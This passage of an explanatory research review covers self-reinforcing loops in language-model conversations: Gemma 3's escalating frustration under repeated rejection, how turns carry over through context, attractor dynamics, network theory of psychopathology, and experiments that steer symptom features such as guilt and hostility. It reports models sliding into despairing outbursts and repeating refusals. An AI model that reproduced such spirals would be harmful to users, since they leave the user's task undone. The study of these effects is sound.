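# Self-sustaining feedback loops in language models across conversation turns

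## How could a language model get caught in a loop of its own making?

A chatbot is a language model, a program that continues text. Before it writes each reply, it reads the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A mood or phrase that enters one reply therefore becomes part of the input for the next, and it may keep itself going after whatever triggered it is gone. In psychology, the network theory of psychopathology similarly explains a mental disorder as symptoms that keep one another active.

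Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, describe a case that looks like such a loop. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, number puzzles with no solution, and answered every attempt with some version of "that's not right". The early replies apologise and start again. Later ones contain lines such as "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and the worst break down into capital letters and rows of crying emojis. A second model gave each reply a frustration score from 0 to 10 for the negative emotion it expressed. The average rose from 1.5 on the first reply to 5.5 on the eighth. Dhoot and Shah, in *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, found that Google's newer Gemma 4 gets far less frustrated under the same treatment.

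A rise like Gemma's is called a distress spiral. The term describes the wording of the replies over several turns (a turn is one message from the user or the model) and doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Gemma's earlier despairing replies may have made its later ones more despairing, but the user also kept up the rejections to the end, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two causes. Separating them requires knowing what passes from one turn to the next.

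### What passes from one turn to the next

The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. In a chat, this includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the list at one position with the lists at earlier positions and mixes in information from those that match best. Another operation transforms each list separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

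After the final layer, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It draws one token, appends it to the context, and repeats the procedure until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. This process does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

The model also keeps nothing between turns. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to its Claude models as "stateless", meaning that the developer's program sends the full history with every request. OpenAI describes its text requests in the same way and tells developers to append each output to the next input. Both companies can also store the conversation so that developers don't have to resend it, but the model still has to process it, and OpenAI still bills the earlier tokens as input.

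To compute attention for a new token, a language model needs two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Serving software keeps these in a cache so that the model need not compute them again, as Hugging Face's *Cache strategies* explains. The cache cannot preserve a mood apart from the words, because the model computes keys and values from its activations by a fixed rule, and it computes the activations from the context. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that the cache carries no additional information in the standard design. They also tested six small models with and without the cache, and each model wrote exactly the same thirty tokens both times when it always took the most probable token.

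*The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that in standard 16-bit arithmetic, runs with and without a cache produced different text in every model tried. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that both runs do their sums in the same order. In practice, a cache changes the order, which changes the rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the discrepancy shrinks by at least eight orders of magnitude. Rounding can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, but it doesn't store information about the conversation.

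Hidden reasoning matters more. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and OpenAI lets developers carry this reasoning over into later turns. The context then contains more of the model's own words than the user can see, and the hidden words feed into the next reply in the same way as the visible ones.

In symbols, let C<sub>n</sub> be the context before the model's nth reply, R<sub>n</sub> that reply (with any reasoning that the software retains) and U<sub>n+1</sub> the user's next message. The model draws R<sub>n</sub> from probabilities that depend on C<sub>n</sub> alone, and then

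C<sub>n+1</sub> = C<sub>n</sub> + R<sub>n</sub> + U<sub>n+1</sub>

where the plus sign means joining texts end to end. Whatever the conversation's past does to the next reply, it does through C. In very long chats the software may also cut or summarise old turns, and what it removes has no further effect.

### From carry-over to a loop

A loop could form because a model's output becomes part of its context, the context affects its activations, and the activations shape its next output. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mundane example from a real chat. A user asked for code that grouped data using a method called UMAP, and some turns later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model copied over a setting that belonged to its earlier UMAP code, which caused a bug. When its earlier reply was removed from the context, the model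 wrote correct code for the same request.

To see what happens in the middle of the circuit, researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to concepts such as guilt. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for features for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, averaged the activations over the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. A probe measures how strongly a feature is active at a given point in a text. Steering strengthens or weakens the concept by adding the feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it. Researchers can use steering to test whether a feature contributes to a behaviour, because a probe can show only that the two occur together.

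On only eight prompts, emotion probes applied just before Claude's reply predicted the reply's emotion better (a correlation of 0.87) than the same probes applied at the end of the user's message (0.59). So the model's activations already contain much of the reply's tone when it starts to write. But Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that lasts in the activations by itself. The emotion features track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, so for a mood to persist over many turns, the model has to reconstruct it each time by attending to earlier text.

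A loop requires more than influence from one turn to the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked three open models series of related questions and recorded whether each answer showed a given behaviour, such as a refusal or a factual error. They added the probability that the behaviour recurs right after an answer that showed it to the probability that it stays absent right after an answer that did not. If the previous answer made no difference, the sum would be 1. It was almost 1.6 for refusals and a little over 1.1 for factual errors.

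In a simple two-state model of this kind, the excess over 1 is the fraction of the influence that survives each further turn. For refusals that fraction is a little under 0.6, so the influence is real but fades, with less than a tenth left after five turns. A self-sustaining loop is a state that persists after its trigger has gone because the model's own output keeps producing it. For gloom to persist this way, each gloomy reply has to make the next one about as gloomy or gloomier.

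### Two look-alikes

A fixed trait can be mistaken for a loop. If Gemma expressed despair at the start of every new chat, its first seven replies wouldn't be needed to explain the despair in its eighth. The first reply in a new chat helps distinguish the two, because a fixed trait would already show there, while a loop takes several turns to build. Gemma's low first score rules out constant despair, but Gemma could still have a fixed tendency to react badly to criticism. Such a tendency might be what makes a loop possible in one model and not in another.

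Repeated provocation is harder to rule out. Each rejection from the user can provoke a bad reply even if the model's earlier replies have no effect. The replies may even get worse this way, because the rejections pile up in the context and eight of them make a stronger prompt than one, so worsening replies don't prove that there is a loop. Gemma's spiral seems to come from both the repeated rejections and the model's own replies. Soligo and colleagues found that it did not build when the user answered "Okay" instead, and that it built much less when they hid the model's earlier replies.

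The carry-over results are open to the same doubt. Simhi and colleagues deliberately placed similar questions next to each other, so two refusals in a row may partly reflect two similar requests. The effect weakened when they shuffled the questions, which fits both this explanation and their view that a coherent conversation keeps the model repeating its earlier behavior.

### Attractors, basins and hysteresis

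Researchers often borrow words for these states from dynamical systems, the mathematics of how something changes step by step under a fixed rule. An attractor is a state that a system moves toward from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. Similarly, raindrops that land a metre apart on opposite sides of a ridge can drain into different lakes.

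A system shows hysteresis when leaving a state takes a larger change than entering it did. A small steering error can put a car in a ditch, but getting it out may take a tow truck. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes a similar pattern within single answers. Disturbing one step of a correct answer made it false in 87.5% of cases, while answers already going wrong tended to stay wrong after a single disturbance.

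The vocabulary is somewhat figurative when applied to conversations. The context normally grows with every turn, so a chat does not strictly return to an earlier state. Instead, some summary of the replies settles, such as their tone or subject, and whether a chat counts as settled can depend on which summary is chosen.

### Four tests

A conversational state is a self-sustaining loop if it outlasts its trigger and depends on the model's own earlier output. It is an attractor if the conversation returns to it after a small disturbance and reaches it from different starting points. A state can be one without being the other. A chat might get stuck in a loop that it reaches only along one rare path, or training might lead a model to the same endpoint from every starting point, with its earlier output having little effect.

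The four tests concern how a pattern in text keeps going, not whether the model feels anything, and even a dull stock phrase could pass all of them. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their emotion features do not imply subjective experience. Soligo and colleagues leave open whether Gemma's outbursts come from coherent internal states, role-play or patterns learned from human writing.

An experimenter can test whether a state outlasts its trigger by stopping the provocation, continuing with neutral messages, and comparing the replies with those in a chat that never contained the provocation. Some of the trigger remains, because the earlier provoking messages, such as rejections, stay in the context and the model processes them again for every reply. Ordinary carry-over also takes a few turns to fade. Gloomy replies that last only one or two turns are therefore weak evidence of a self-sustaining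 loop.

Developers supply the conversation history, so they can test how a model's own output affects it by rewriting its earlier replies. Anthropic notes that these replies need not have come from Claude. Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with a short placeholder and left the user's messages unchanged. Experimenters can also introduce a state instead of removing one. Dhoot and Shah edited six earlier replies to sound frustrated; Gemma 3's next replies also sounded frustrated, while Gemma 4's sounded less so. A prefill does this within a single reply by supplying opening text that the model must continue. Deleting replies removes the record of failed attempts along with their tone, so a cleaner comparison would keep the wrong answers but rewrite them calmly.

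*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) shows how easy it is to misread tests of whether a loop returns after a disturbance. In the study, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extended its own text for thirty steps, with foreign text inserted partway through. About forty tokens, or two sentences, were enough to make half of the runs end in a different group of outputs from an undisturbed twin. But two undisturbed twins already ended in different groups about 35% of the time, because tokens are drawn at random.

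Much of the movement was also temporary. When the loop retained only the last 12,000 characters, about 16% of runs moved to a new group and were still there at the end. When it retained everything, insertions of 1,500 tokens left 75 to 80% of runs outside their original group. Some of the apparent pull back to the old state therefore occurred because the inserted text had dropped out of the context. This is one author's work on one family of models, but the same precautions apply to other studies: running undisturbed controls, measuring late, and checking what the context still contains.

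Ko and Geiping (2026) examine conversations with different starts in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They used self-play, a conversation between two copies of the same model, and had the copies debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They represented each reply as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and corrected for the topic. The conversations began in a region that all the models shared. Over the turns, each model moved to a region of its own across topics, in repeated runs, and when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. A trait already present in the first reply would not produce this gradual separation. However, the starts differed mainly in topic, so a model that ends up in the same region across these debates might end up in a different one after a request for help with a spreadsheet.

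## What does the network theory of psychopathology say?

Some mental disorders outlast the event that set them off. Post-traumatic stress disorder continues after the danger has passed, and depression can persist long after the loss of a spouse. Borsboom (2017), in *A network theory of mental disorders*, attributes this persistence to symptoms activating one another, which keeps them going without the original trigger.

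One of Borsboom's examples is a person who believes that other people can read their mind. The belief makes the person suspicious, so they avoid company. They then meet nobody who might correct the belief, and it grows stronger. Most of these causal links are ordinary. For example, people who don't sleep get tired, and people who lose interest in things may feel guilty about it. Some links depend on society. Heroin dependence, for instance, leads to trouble with the police only where the drug is illegal.

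In a symptom network, each symptom is a node. A link joins two symptoms if changing one would change the probability of the other.

### One hidden disease or many small causes

Doctors usually explain a group of symptoms by a common cause. A lung tumour can make a patient cough up blood, feel chest pain and run short of breath, and all three fade if treatment destroys the tumour. Many psychiatrists have looked for a similar common cause of depression or schizophrenia, usually in the brain. According to *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, this view is influential, but there is little evidence that such causes exist.

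Borsboom argues that the search failed because most mental disorders have no such central cause. In a commentary on the theory, Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017) describe symptoms as parts of a disorder. Depression would then consist of low mood, poor sleep, fatigue and their effects on one another, much as a traffic jam consists of cars that block one another.

The two views make different predictions about treatment. If a tumour is causing a patient's chest pain and bloody cough, a painkiller may relieve the pain, but the patient will keep coughing blood. If depression is a network, better sleep should reduce fatigue, which may in turn improve concentration and mood.

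Biology still matters in the network theory. Inflammation, for example, can cause fatigue and low mood. Borsboom counts it as an outside influence, even though it occurs inside the body, because no node in the symptom network stands for it.

Borsboom divides the development of a disorder into four phases. At first the network is quiet. An outside event then activates some symptoms, and these activate their neighbours. If the links are strong enough, the symptoms keep one another active even after the event is gone. This persistence, called hysteresis, is one of the theory's five principles.

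When the links between symptoms are weak, a severe event can still cause many symptoms, but they fade. Borsboom suggests that normal grief works this way. A grieving person may have the same symptoms as someone with major depression, and only the later course of the symptoms shows the difference. A person with strong links may have no symptoms for now, yet fall ill after a modest setback. Borsboom therefore defines mental health by whether the network returns to its quiet state after a disturbance, not just by whether symptoms are absent.

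The theory also explains why people so often have two disorders at once. Insomnia that begins as part of post-traumatic stress can cause fatigue and poor concentration, which are also symptoms of depression, and these can trigger other symptoms of depression. Borsboom thinks the theory fits disorders with a fairly clear onset, such as depression, panic disorder and phobias. It is less clear how the theory would apply to conditions that develop slowly over childhood, such as autism.

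### A simulated depression

Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016) turned these ideas into a simulation in *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System*. They started with interviews with 8,973 twins, who reported which of 14 depression symptoms they had had for at least five days in the past year. The researchers used how the symptoms occurred together to estimate the strength of each link and a threshold for each symptom.

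Each simulated symptom is either on (X = 1) or off (X = 0). At time t, symptom i receives an input

A<sub>i</sub>(t) = c Σ<sub>j</sub> W<sub>ij</sub> X<sub>j</sub>(t − 1) + S<sub>i</sub>(t)

where W<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the link between symptoms i and j, and S<sub>i</sub> is stress from outside. The number c multiplies every link, so it sets the coupling, the overall strength of the links. The probability that the symptom is on is then

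P(X<sub>i</sub>(t) = 1) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>b<sub>i</sub> − A<sub>i</sub>(t)</sup>)

where b<sub>i</sub> is the threshold. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An input equal to the threshold gives a probability of one half, and each further unit of input raises the odds by the same factor.

Cramer and colleagues first ran the simulation without stress, starting with every symptom off. With weak coupling (c = 0.8), up to seven symptoms came on together, then went off again without any change in the settings. With medium coupling (c = 1.1), more symptoms came on, but the system still recovered quickly. With strong coupling (c = 2), it soon settled into a state with most or all symptoms on and stayed there.

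They then raised stress slowly from −15 to 15 and lowered it again. Negative values stand for conditions that protect against symptoms. The number of symptoms rose and fell smoothly when coupling was weak. With strong coupling, it jumped from almost none to almost all at a stress of about 2 and did not jump back until stress had fallen to about −4, a pattern called hysteresis.

The simulation shows that strong links are sufficient for this behaviour, but not that depressed people have such links, because the researchers chose the values of c themselves. The medium setting is closest to the estimates from the twins (which correspond to c = 1), and that network recovered by itself when there was no stress. Cramer and colleagues cite studies that found stronger links in patients than in healthy people or patients in remission. But most such studies compare groups at a single time, so they can't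 establish that the strong links came first.

### The same idea in one equation

A simpler model follows only the average activity of the symptoms. Kossakowski, Gordijn and colleagues (2019), in *Applying a Dynamical Systems Model and Network Theory to Major Depressive Disorder*, made a similar reduction so that they could estimate from a person's data whether a change of mood was likely. If all the symptoms in Cramer's model have equal links and a threshold of 4, the average version is

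p' = σ(kp − 4 + s)

Here p is the fraction of symptoms active now, p' is the fraction at the next step, k is the coupling, s is stress and σ is the logistic function. The table shows two networks going through the same shock, a stress of 3 that lasts until p stops changing.

| | Strong coupling (k = 8) | Weak coupling (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| After one step of the shock | 0.30 | 0.28 |
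| After two steps | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| After three steps | over 0.99 | 0.59 |
| When p has settled | over 0.99 | 0.80 |
| One step after the shock ends | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Two steps after | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Much later | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The two networks look almost the same before the shock and after its first step, but they differ in whether the symptoms can keep one another active once the shock ends. When 98% of symptoms are active and k is 8, the symptoms supply an input of about 7.8 to one another, well over the threshold of 4. When 80% are active and k is 3, they supply only 2.4, so activity falls as soon as the shock ends.

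Without stress, the strongly coupled network has two attractors, at p = 0.02 and p = 0.98, and the boundary between their basins is at p = 0.5. The length of a shock therefore matters as well as its size. A shock that lasts one step raises p to only 0.30, and p then falls back to 0.02. If the same shock lasts two steps, p reaches 0.81 and continues to climb to 0.98 after the shock ends.

When k is 8, a lasting stress of slightly more than 1.07 tips the quiet network into the active state, but stress has to fall below −1.07 to tip it back. This hysteresis is impossible when k is 4 or less, because the network then has only one resting level for each level of stress. The equation isn't specific to people, so it could also describe symptom-like features in a language model if they activate one another.

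### What the theory implies for treatment

Borsboom sorts treatments by the part of the network they change. One kind removes the trigger, another deactivates a symptom directly, and a third weakens a link between symptoms. A clinician might help the drug user with the delusion described earlier quit the drug that brings on the psychosis, or prescribe medication that suppresses the delusion. Therapy could teach the person to keep seeing friends when the delusion returns, which would weaken its link to isolation.

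In the equation, removing the trigger is enough for the weakly coupled network to recover, but the strongly coupled one stays active once p has reached 0.98. Deactivating enough symptoms to push p down to 0.4 brings recovery there, but at 0.6 the remaining symptoms reactivate the rest. Weakening the links from 8 to 6 removes the active attractor, and p falls to 0.02 in about eight steps.

A smaller change in the links can also help. When k is 7, the active attractor still exists, but the boundary between the basins moves from 0.5 to about 0.68, so lowering p to 0.6 is now enough for recovery. Borsboom likewise expects that successful treatment will usually combine weakening the links, which makes the healthy state easier to reach, with reducing the symptoms directly.

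Cramer and colleagues interpret existing therapies in the same way. In exposure therapy, for example, a patient who fears spiders looks at real ones until the link between seeing one and feeling fear weakens. But a therapy's success supports the theory only modestly, since someone who believes in a hidden disease can say the therapy treated it.

### Do estimated networks replicate?

A therapist would need to know the network to choose which link to weaken. Researchers usually estimate it from questionnaires, drawing a link where two symptoms are still associated after accounting for all the others. In *Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability*, Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2017) tested this approach on symptoms of depression and anxiety in two similar surveys of about 9,000 people each. Simple correlation networks were stable, but three more elaborate kinds,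 which try to separate direct links from indirect ones, were not. Only 13 to 21% of links were consistent across these elaborate networks, and 44% of the symptoms were ranked the most influential on some measure in at least one of them.

Borsboom and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *False alarm?* (2017) and concluded instead that every kind of network replicated very well. They argued that Forbes and colleagues had implemented one method incorrectly and had wrongly expected different kinds of network to agree with one another. They also blamed the interviews, which skipped some questions depending on earlier answers. Counting skipped symptoms as absent can make symptoms seem more closely related than they are.

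The dispute is partly about what has to replicate. Fried, Eidhof and colleagues estimated networks of 16 symptoms in four groups of trauma patients, 2,782 people in all, and found correlations of 0.62 to 0.74 between the network structures. Forbes's group then examined the same four networks, along with two of depression and anxiety, in *Quantifying the Reliability and Replicability of Psychopathology Network Characteristics*. They reported that 39 to 49% of the links in each network failed to replicate when the networks were compared in pairs. Both results can be true, because two networks can be similar overall and still differ in many individual links. Some estimation methods make such differences more likely by setting weak links to zero, so a link just above the cutoff in one sample can disappear in the next.

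Later evidence supports caution about individual links. *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (2026) reanalysed 293 networks from 126 papers and found strong evidence for the presence or absence of a link in fewer than 20% of cases. In about a third of cases, the data were inconclusive. Larger samples gave firmer results. The analysis does not conclude that the published networks are wrong. In patients treated for social anxiety, *Network changes in psychopathological symptoms following cognitive behavioral therapy* found that the medium and strong links were stable, but that the ranking of symptoms by influence was very unreliable after treatment. These problems weaken recommendations to treat a particular symptom first more than they weaken the general idea that symptoms affect one another.

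### From groups to causes within a person

A symptom network estimated from a group may not describe any one person in that group, even if the network replicates perfectly. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practised more, but any one typist makes more mistakes by speeding up. Similarly, insomnia and guilt might occur in the same people without either causing the other. Cramer and colleagues used differences between twins to simulate changes within one person, and acknowledge that results from groups may not apply to individuals.

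*A network perspective on suicidal behavior* cites a proof by Kruis and Maris that network models are statistically equivalent to models with a hidden common cause, the network theory's main rival. A good fit to survey data therefore can't show which is correct. The paper recommends using networks to suggest hypotheses and testing these by other means. A direct test would be to change one symptom in a person and see whether the others change too.

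To address the problem of individuals, Borsboom proposes estimating a separate network for each patient. Clinicians can ask patients which of their symptoms cause which, or have them record their moods several times a day. But patients may be wrong about causes, and in the mood records, an unrecorded event, such as an argument at work, can affect two moods in succession and make the first seem to cause the second.

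It is also unclear what a link consists of. Cramer and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that a link from insomnia to fatigue might stand for a process in the body, while one from sadness to worthlessness might stand for brooding. *Advancing the Network Theory of Mental Disorders* (Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues, 2024) addresses this gap for panic disorder by replacing unspecified links with equations for specific processes. In its model, a racing heart and other signs of bodily arousal make a person feel threatened, and the sense of threat increases the arousal. A slower process in the body then brings arousal down, so each attack ends by itself.

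The disorder can still persist, because the attacks teach the person to fear arousal, and escaping or avoiding situations prevents them from learning that arousal is harmless. The model can reproduce sudden attacks, the onset of the disorder and the benefit of cognitive behavioural therapy. It shows that these processes could produce panic disorder, but simulations alone cannot establish that they do so in patients.

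### Slow recovery as a warning sign

If depression has a tipping point, a person's mood should recover more slowly from small upsets as that point approaches, which researchers call critical slowing down. In the equation with a k of 8, about a sixth of a small disturbance is left after one step when there is no stress, but about 70% is left at a stress of 1, just short of the tipping point at 1.07. Slower recovery makes successive moods more alike, which statisticians measure as autocorrelation, and also makes moods vary more widely. Cramer and colleagues saw autocorrelation rise in their simulation before jumps in both directions.

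Van de Leemput and colleagues ran the first explicit test in depression in 2014, with 535 people from the general population and 93 depressed patients. In both groups, the moods of people whose symptoms were about to change had higher autocorrelation and variance, and were more strongly correlated with each other. The theory predicts that these signals rise within one person before a change, but the study compared different people, and perhaps those with persistent moods are simply more prone to change.

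Wichers and Groot (2016), in *Critical slowing down as a personalized early warning signal for depression*, reported such a rise in a 57-year-old man with a history of depression. Over 239 days he recorded his moods 1,474 times while he came off an antidepressant, without knowing when his dose would start to be reduced. His depressive symptoms rose abruptly around day 127, about four weeks after he had stopped the drug completely. Autocorrelation and variance had risen beforehand, and his moods had come to predict one another more strongly. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one man, and withdrawal from the drug may have changed his moods directly.

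Larger studies have found a much weaker signal. *Detecting impending symptom transitions using early-warning signals in individuals receiving treatment* (2023) followed 41 depressed people who were starting psychological treatment. Autocorrelation rose in at least one type of mood for 89% of those whose symptoms then shifted, but also for 62.5% of those whose symptoms did not. Variance rose in only about a tenth of each group. Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, followed 37 formerly depressed people who were stopping antidepressants. People who relapsed had more than three times as many signals as those who stayed well, but signals preceded only about a third of relapses.

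One reply to such results is that the signals appear only under particular conditions. In simulations reported in *Anticipating critical transitions in psychological systems using early warning signals* (Dablander, Pichler and colleagues, 2022), whether the signals appeared depended strongly on the details of the system, and random noise easily hid them. According to Physician's Weekly, a review by Cui and colleagues makes the related point that the tests assume the person starts from a steady state and the change is a tipping point.

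A relapse without a warning signal therefore doesn't refute the network theory. The relapse may have been gradual, or a new misfortune may have caused it too suddenly for any slowing to show. But this defence makes the theory harder to test unless researchers can establish, without using the warning signals, which relapses were tipping points. For clinical use, *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) calls for real-time predictions of whether and when a particular person will change. Most of the evidence so far comes from mood records that researchers analysed after they knew who had relapsed.

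## Do language models contain symptoms that keep one another active?

Researchers can rarely change just one symptom in a person to see whether others follow, but in a language model they can strengthen a single feature by steering and then measure the others. Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, which Borsboom co-authored. They steered models toward one symptom, such as guilt, while the models answered questions about themselves, and then put the answers into the context for the next round. Other symptoms also appeared in the answers and persisted after the steering stopped.

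This is good evidence of a self-sustaining loop, at least in an artificial task. It is much less certain that the loop consists of symptoms causing one another, because a model that merely kept its answers consistent with a gloomy self-description would produce similar results.

### Symptoms as features

Lee and colleagues replace each symptom in Borsboom's network with a feature inside the language model, which they call a unit. One unit is linked to another if raising the first in one round of answers raises the second in the next. Steering takes the place of the outside event, such as a bereavement, that triggers a human disorder.

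For the first version of the paper, posted in April 2025, Lee and colleagues began with the symptoms of depression, anxiety and mania, then removed those that didn't suit a language model. They dropped slowed movement and poor attention because these aren't thoughts that a sentence can express, disturbed sleep because programs don't sleep, and apathy because a lack of emotion is normal in an AI. Fourteen symptoms remained, including pessimism, guilt, catastrophic thinking, irritability, risk-seeking and grandiosity.

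The latest version has twelve units for symptoms of depression and mania. Its questions often pair opposite tendencies, such as guilt and lack of remorse, avoiding risks and seeking them, or self-harm and hostility towards others.

The choice of symptoms affects what the experiment can show. Many links in a human symptom network depend on the body, as when insomnia causes fatigue. The symptoms that Lee and colleagues kept are all thoughts, and thoughts are also related by meaning. Someone who expects everything to fail has a reason to avoid risks, so a pessimistic text makes a cautious next sentence more likely even if nothing resembling a disorder is present.

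### A tool that measures and steers

To find the units, Lee and colleagues needed many sentences with known symptoms. In the first version, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote sentences that expressed a given symptom, sentences that did not, and sentences that denied having it. The larger GPT-4o then labelled each sentence, and the researchers discarded those on which the two models disagreed. The remaining sentences included about 37,000 expressing guilt and 106,000 expressing no symptom. The denials and neutral sentences help keep the tool from reacting to the mere mention of a symptom.

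The tool itself is a supervised sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a small network that translates a model's activations into another set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original activations from them:

z = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, z lists how active each unit is, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The autoencoder learns the matrices W and the offsets b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the first version, the autoencoder took its input from layer 10 of Google's Gemma 2 27B and had eight times as many units as x has numbers.

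Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible. In general form, the loss of a supervised sparse autoencoder is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + Σ<sub>j</sub>|z<sub>j</sub>| + Σ<sub>s</sub>CE(y<sub>s</sub>, q<sub>s</sub>)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations, which forces the units to preserve the information in x. The second term adds up the activity of all the units. Each active unit therefore increases the loss, so the autoencoder learns to describe each text with only a few units.

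The third term makes the tool supervised. For each symptom s, the label y<sub>s</sub> is 1 if the sentence expresses the symptom and 0 if it doesn't, and q<sub>s</sub> is the probability of the symptom given by the unit reserved for it. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that is largest for confident mistakes. If a sentence expresses guilt, the penalty is about 0.1 when q is 0.9 and 2.3 when q is 0.1. Without this term, the autoencoder would learn features without labels, and researchers would have to work out afterwards what each one meant. Lee and colleagues gave the terms of their loss equal weight for simplicity.

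The same tool can steer the model by adding λ times a unit's direction in W<sub>dec</sub> to the model's activations. Lee and colleagues found across many prompts that raising λ made the text express the unit's symptom more intensely and made the unit more active.

In the first version, the tool measured each answer only after the steering had been switched off, so the readings don't just reflect the added direction. But they are taken from the finished text, so anything that gets a model to write guilty sentences will raise the guilt unit's reading.

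In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) also found symptom features, which they built from symptom descriptions in clinical questionnaires and used to score other texts. For mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality, the scores ranked texts in the same order as clinicians did. A single direction for depression also gave a depressive text a higher score than a non-depressive one about 79% of the time. These results support the idea that models represent different symptoms separately, but the study didn't test whether one symptom activates another.

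*pSAE-chiatry* searched Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, without using labels. It found 29 features related to suicide and 42 related to sadness, but none for mania or paranoia. A supervised autoencoder would have produced a mania unit anyway, because its training reserves one. The steering tests are therefore the better evidence that Lee and colleagues' units represent the symptoms they are labeled with.

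The units may also overlap. Only 29% of the anxiety sentences in the first version expressed anxiety alone, compared with 80% for aggression. A direction learned from the anxiety sentences may therefore also represent some pessimism or guilt. Steering toward anxiety could then raise other symptoms directly, before any activity spreads from one symptom to another.

### Fifty rounds of answers

The main task has 50 steps, and the model answers the same 30 questions at each step. Some ask directly about a tendency, for example "Do you tend to feel guilty when faced with an accusation?" Others describe a situation, such as having harmed someone or choosing between a risky option and a safe one, and ask what the model would do.

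1. At step 1, the model answers every question with no earlier answers in its context.
2. At step 2, it answers them all again. For each question, the context holds its step 1 answers to the other 29 questions. Its previous answer to the same question is missing, so it cannot simply copy it.
3. Each later step works the same way and uses only the answers from the step before.
4. During steps 1 to 25, the researchers steer the model toward one symptom while it answers four of the 30 questions. It answers the other 26 without steering.
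5. During steps 26 to 50, there is no steering.

Lee and colleagues ran this ten times for each of the twelve units, producing 180,000 answers for one model. Activity spread from the steered unit to others during the first 25 steps, and much of it persisted afterward.

The first version describes the same pattern in more detail, over 100 steps with steering in the first 50. When the steering stopped, the steered unit became less active but often settled above zero, while the average activity of the other units generally held steady. With the same questions but no steering, the units mostly stayed inactive.

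The design removes the trigger more thoroughly than an ordinary chat could, because no provoking messages stay in the context. At step 26 the model still reads four steered answers, but from step 27 on it reads only text it wrote without steering. Any symptom still present at step 50 has lasted through 24 further rounds of the model's own output.

Ordinary carry-over would not last that long. If influence faded as quickly as it did for refusals in Simhi and colleagues' experiments, less than a hundred-thousandth of it would remain. The comparison is rough, because those experiments measured the effect of one previous answer, while here 29 answers act together. Still, the state outlasts its trigger and depends on the model's output, so it meets both conditions for a self-sustaining loop.

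It also resembles the strongly coupled network in the worked example, which stayed quiet or active under the same conditions depending on its past. It is harder to say whether the active state is an attractor. The state persists even though the random choice of words disturbs it a little at every step, but a proper test would insert a few cheerful answers at step 35 and check whether the gloomy answers returned.

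Two details of the first version may have exaggerated the effect. The researchers instructed the model to "express thoughts that have not been expressed in the previous answers". A model that has just described its guilt and must add something new that fits can easily arrive at another symptom, so the instruction may have caused some of the spread. The researchers also scored each symptom at each step by its highest reading among the 22 answers, so one answer expressing strong guilt was enough to keep the guilt score high.

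The revision changed most of the experiment:

| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 27B | Twelve Llama, Gemma and Qwen models |
| Symptom units | 14 | 12 |
| Questions per step | 22 | 30 |
| Steered answers per step | 8 | 4 |
| Steps with steering | 1 to 50 | 1 to 25 |
| Steps without steering | 51 to 100 | 26 to 50 |
| Simulations of behaviour | None | Counselling and a game |
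| Test of corrective instructions | No comparison between joint and single activation | Joint activation compared with single activation |

Most of these changes strengthen the evidence. The push is smaller, the effect appears in more than one model, and the questions are less blunt than in the first version, which asked "Do you have guilt?" and repeated that form for all fourteen symptoms.

### Two clusters and a causal graph

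Units active at one step tended to predict which units were active at the next, and the twelve units formed two clusters based on these relations. Lee and colleagues drew the units from two disorders, so two clusters are roughly what one would expect from a model that has learned which symptoms belong together, which it could have learned from any psychiatry textbook.

To get from correlations to causes, Lee and colleagues used an algorithm called J-PCMCI+. It draws an arrow from one unit to another if the first unit's activity at one step helps predict the second's at the next, even after accounting for the remaining units. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled versions of the data from the steered steps and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 70% of them. The resulting graph contains cycles, in which influence travels from one unit through others and back again, and without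 them activity would die out once the steering ended.

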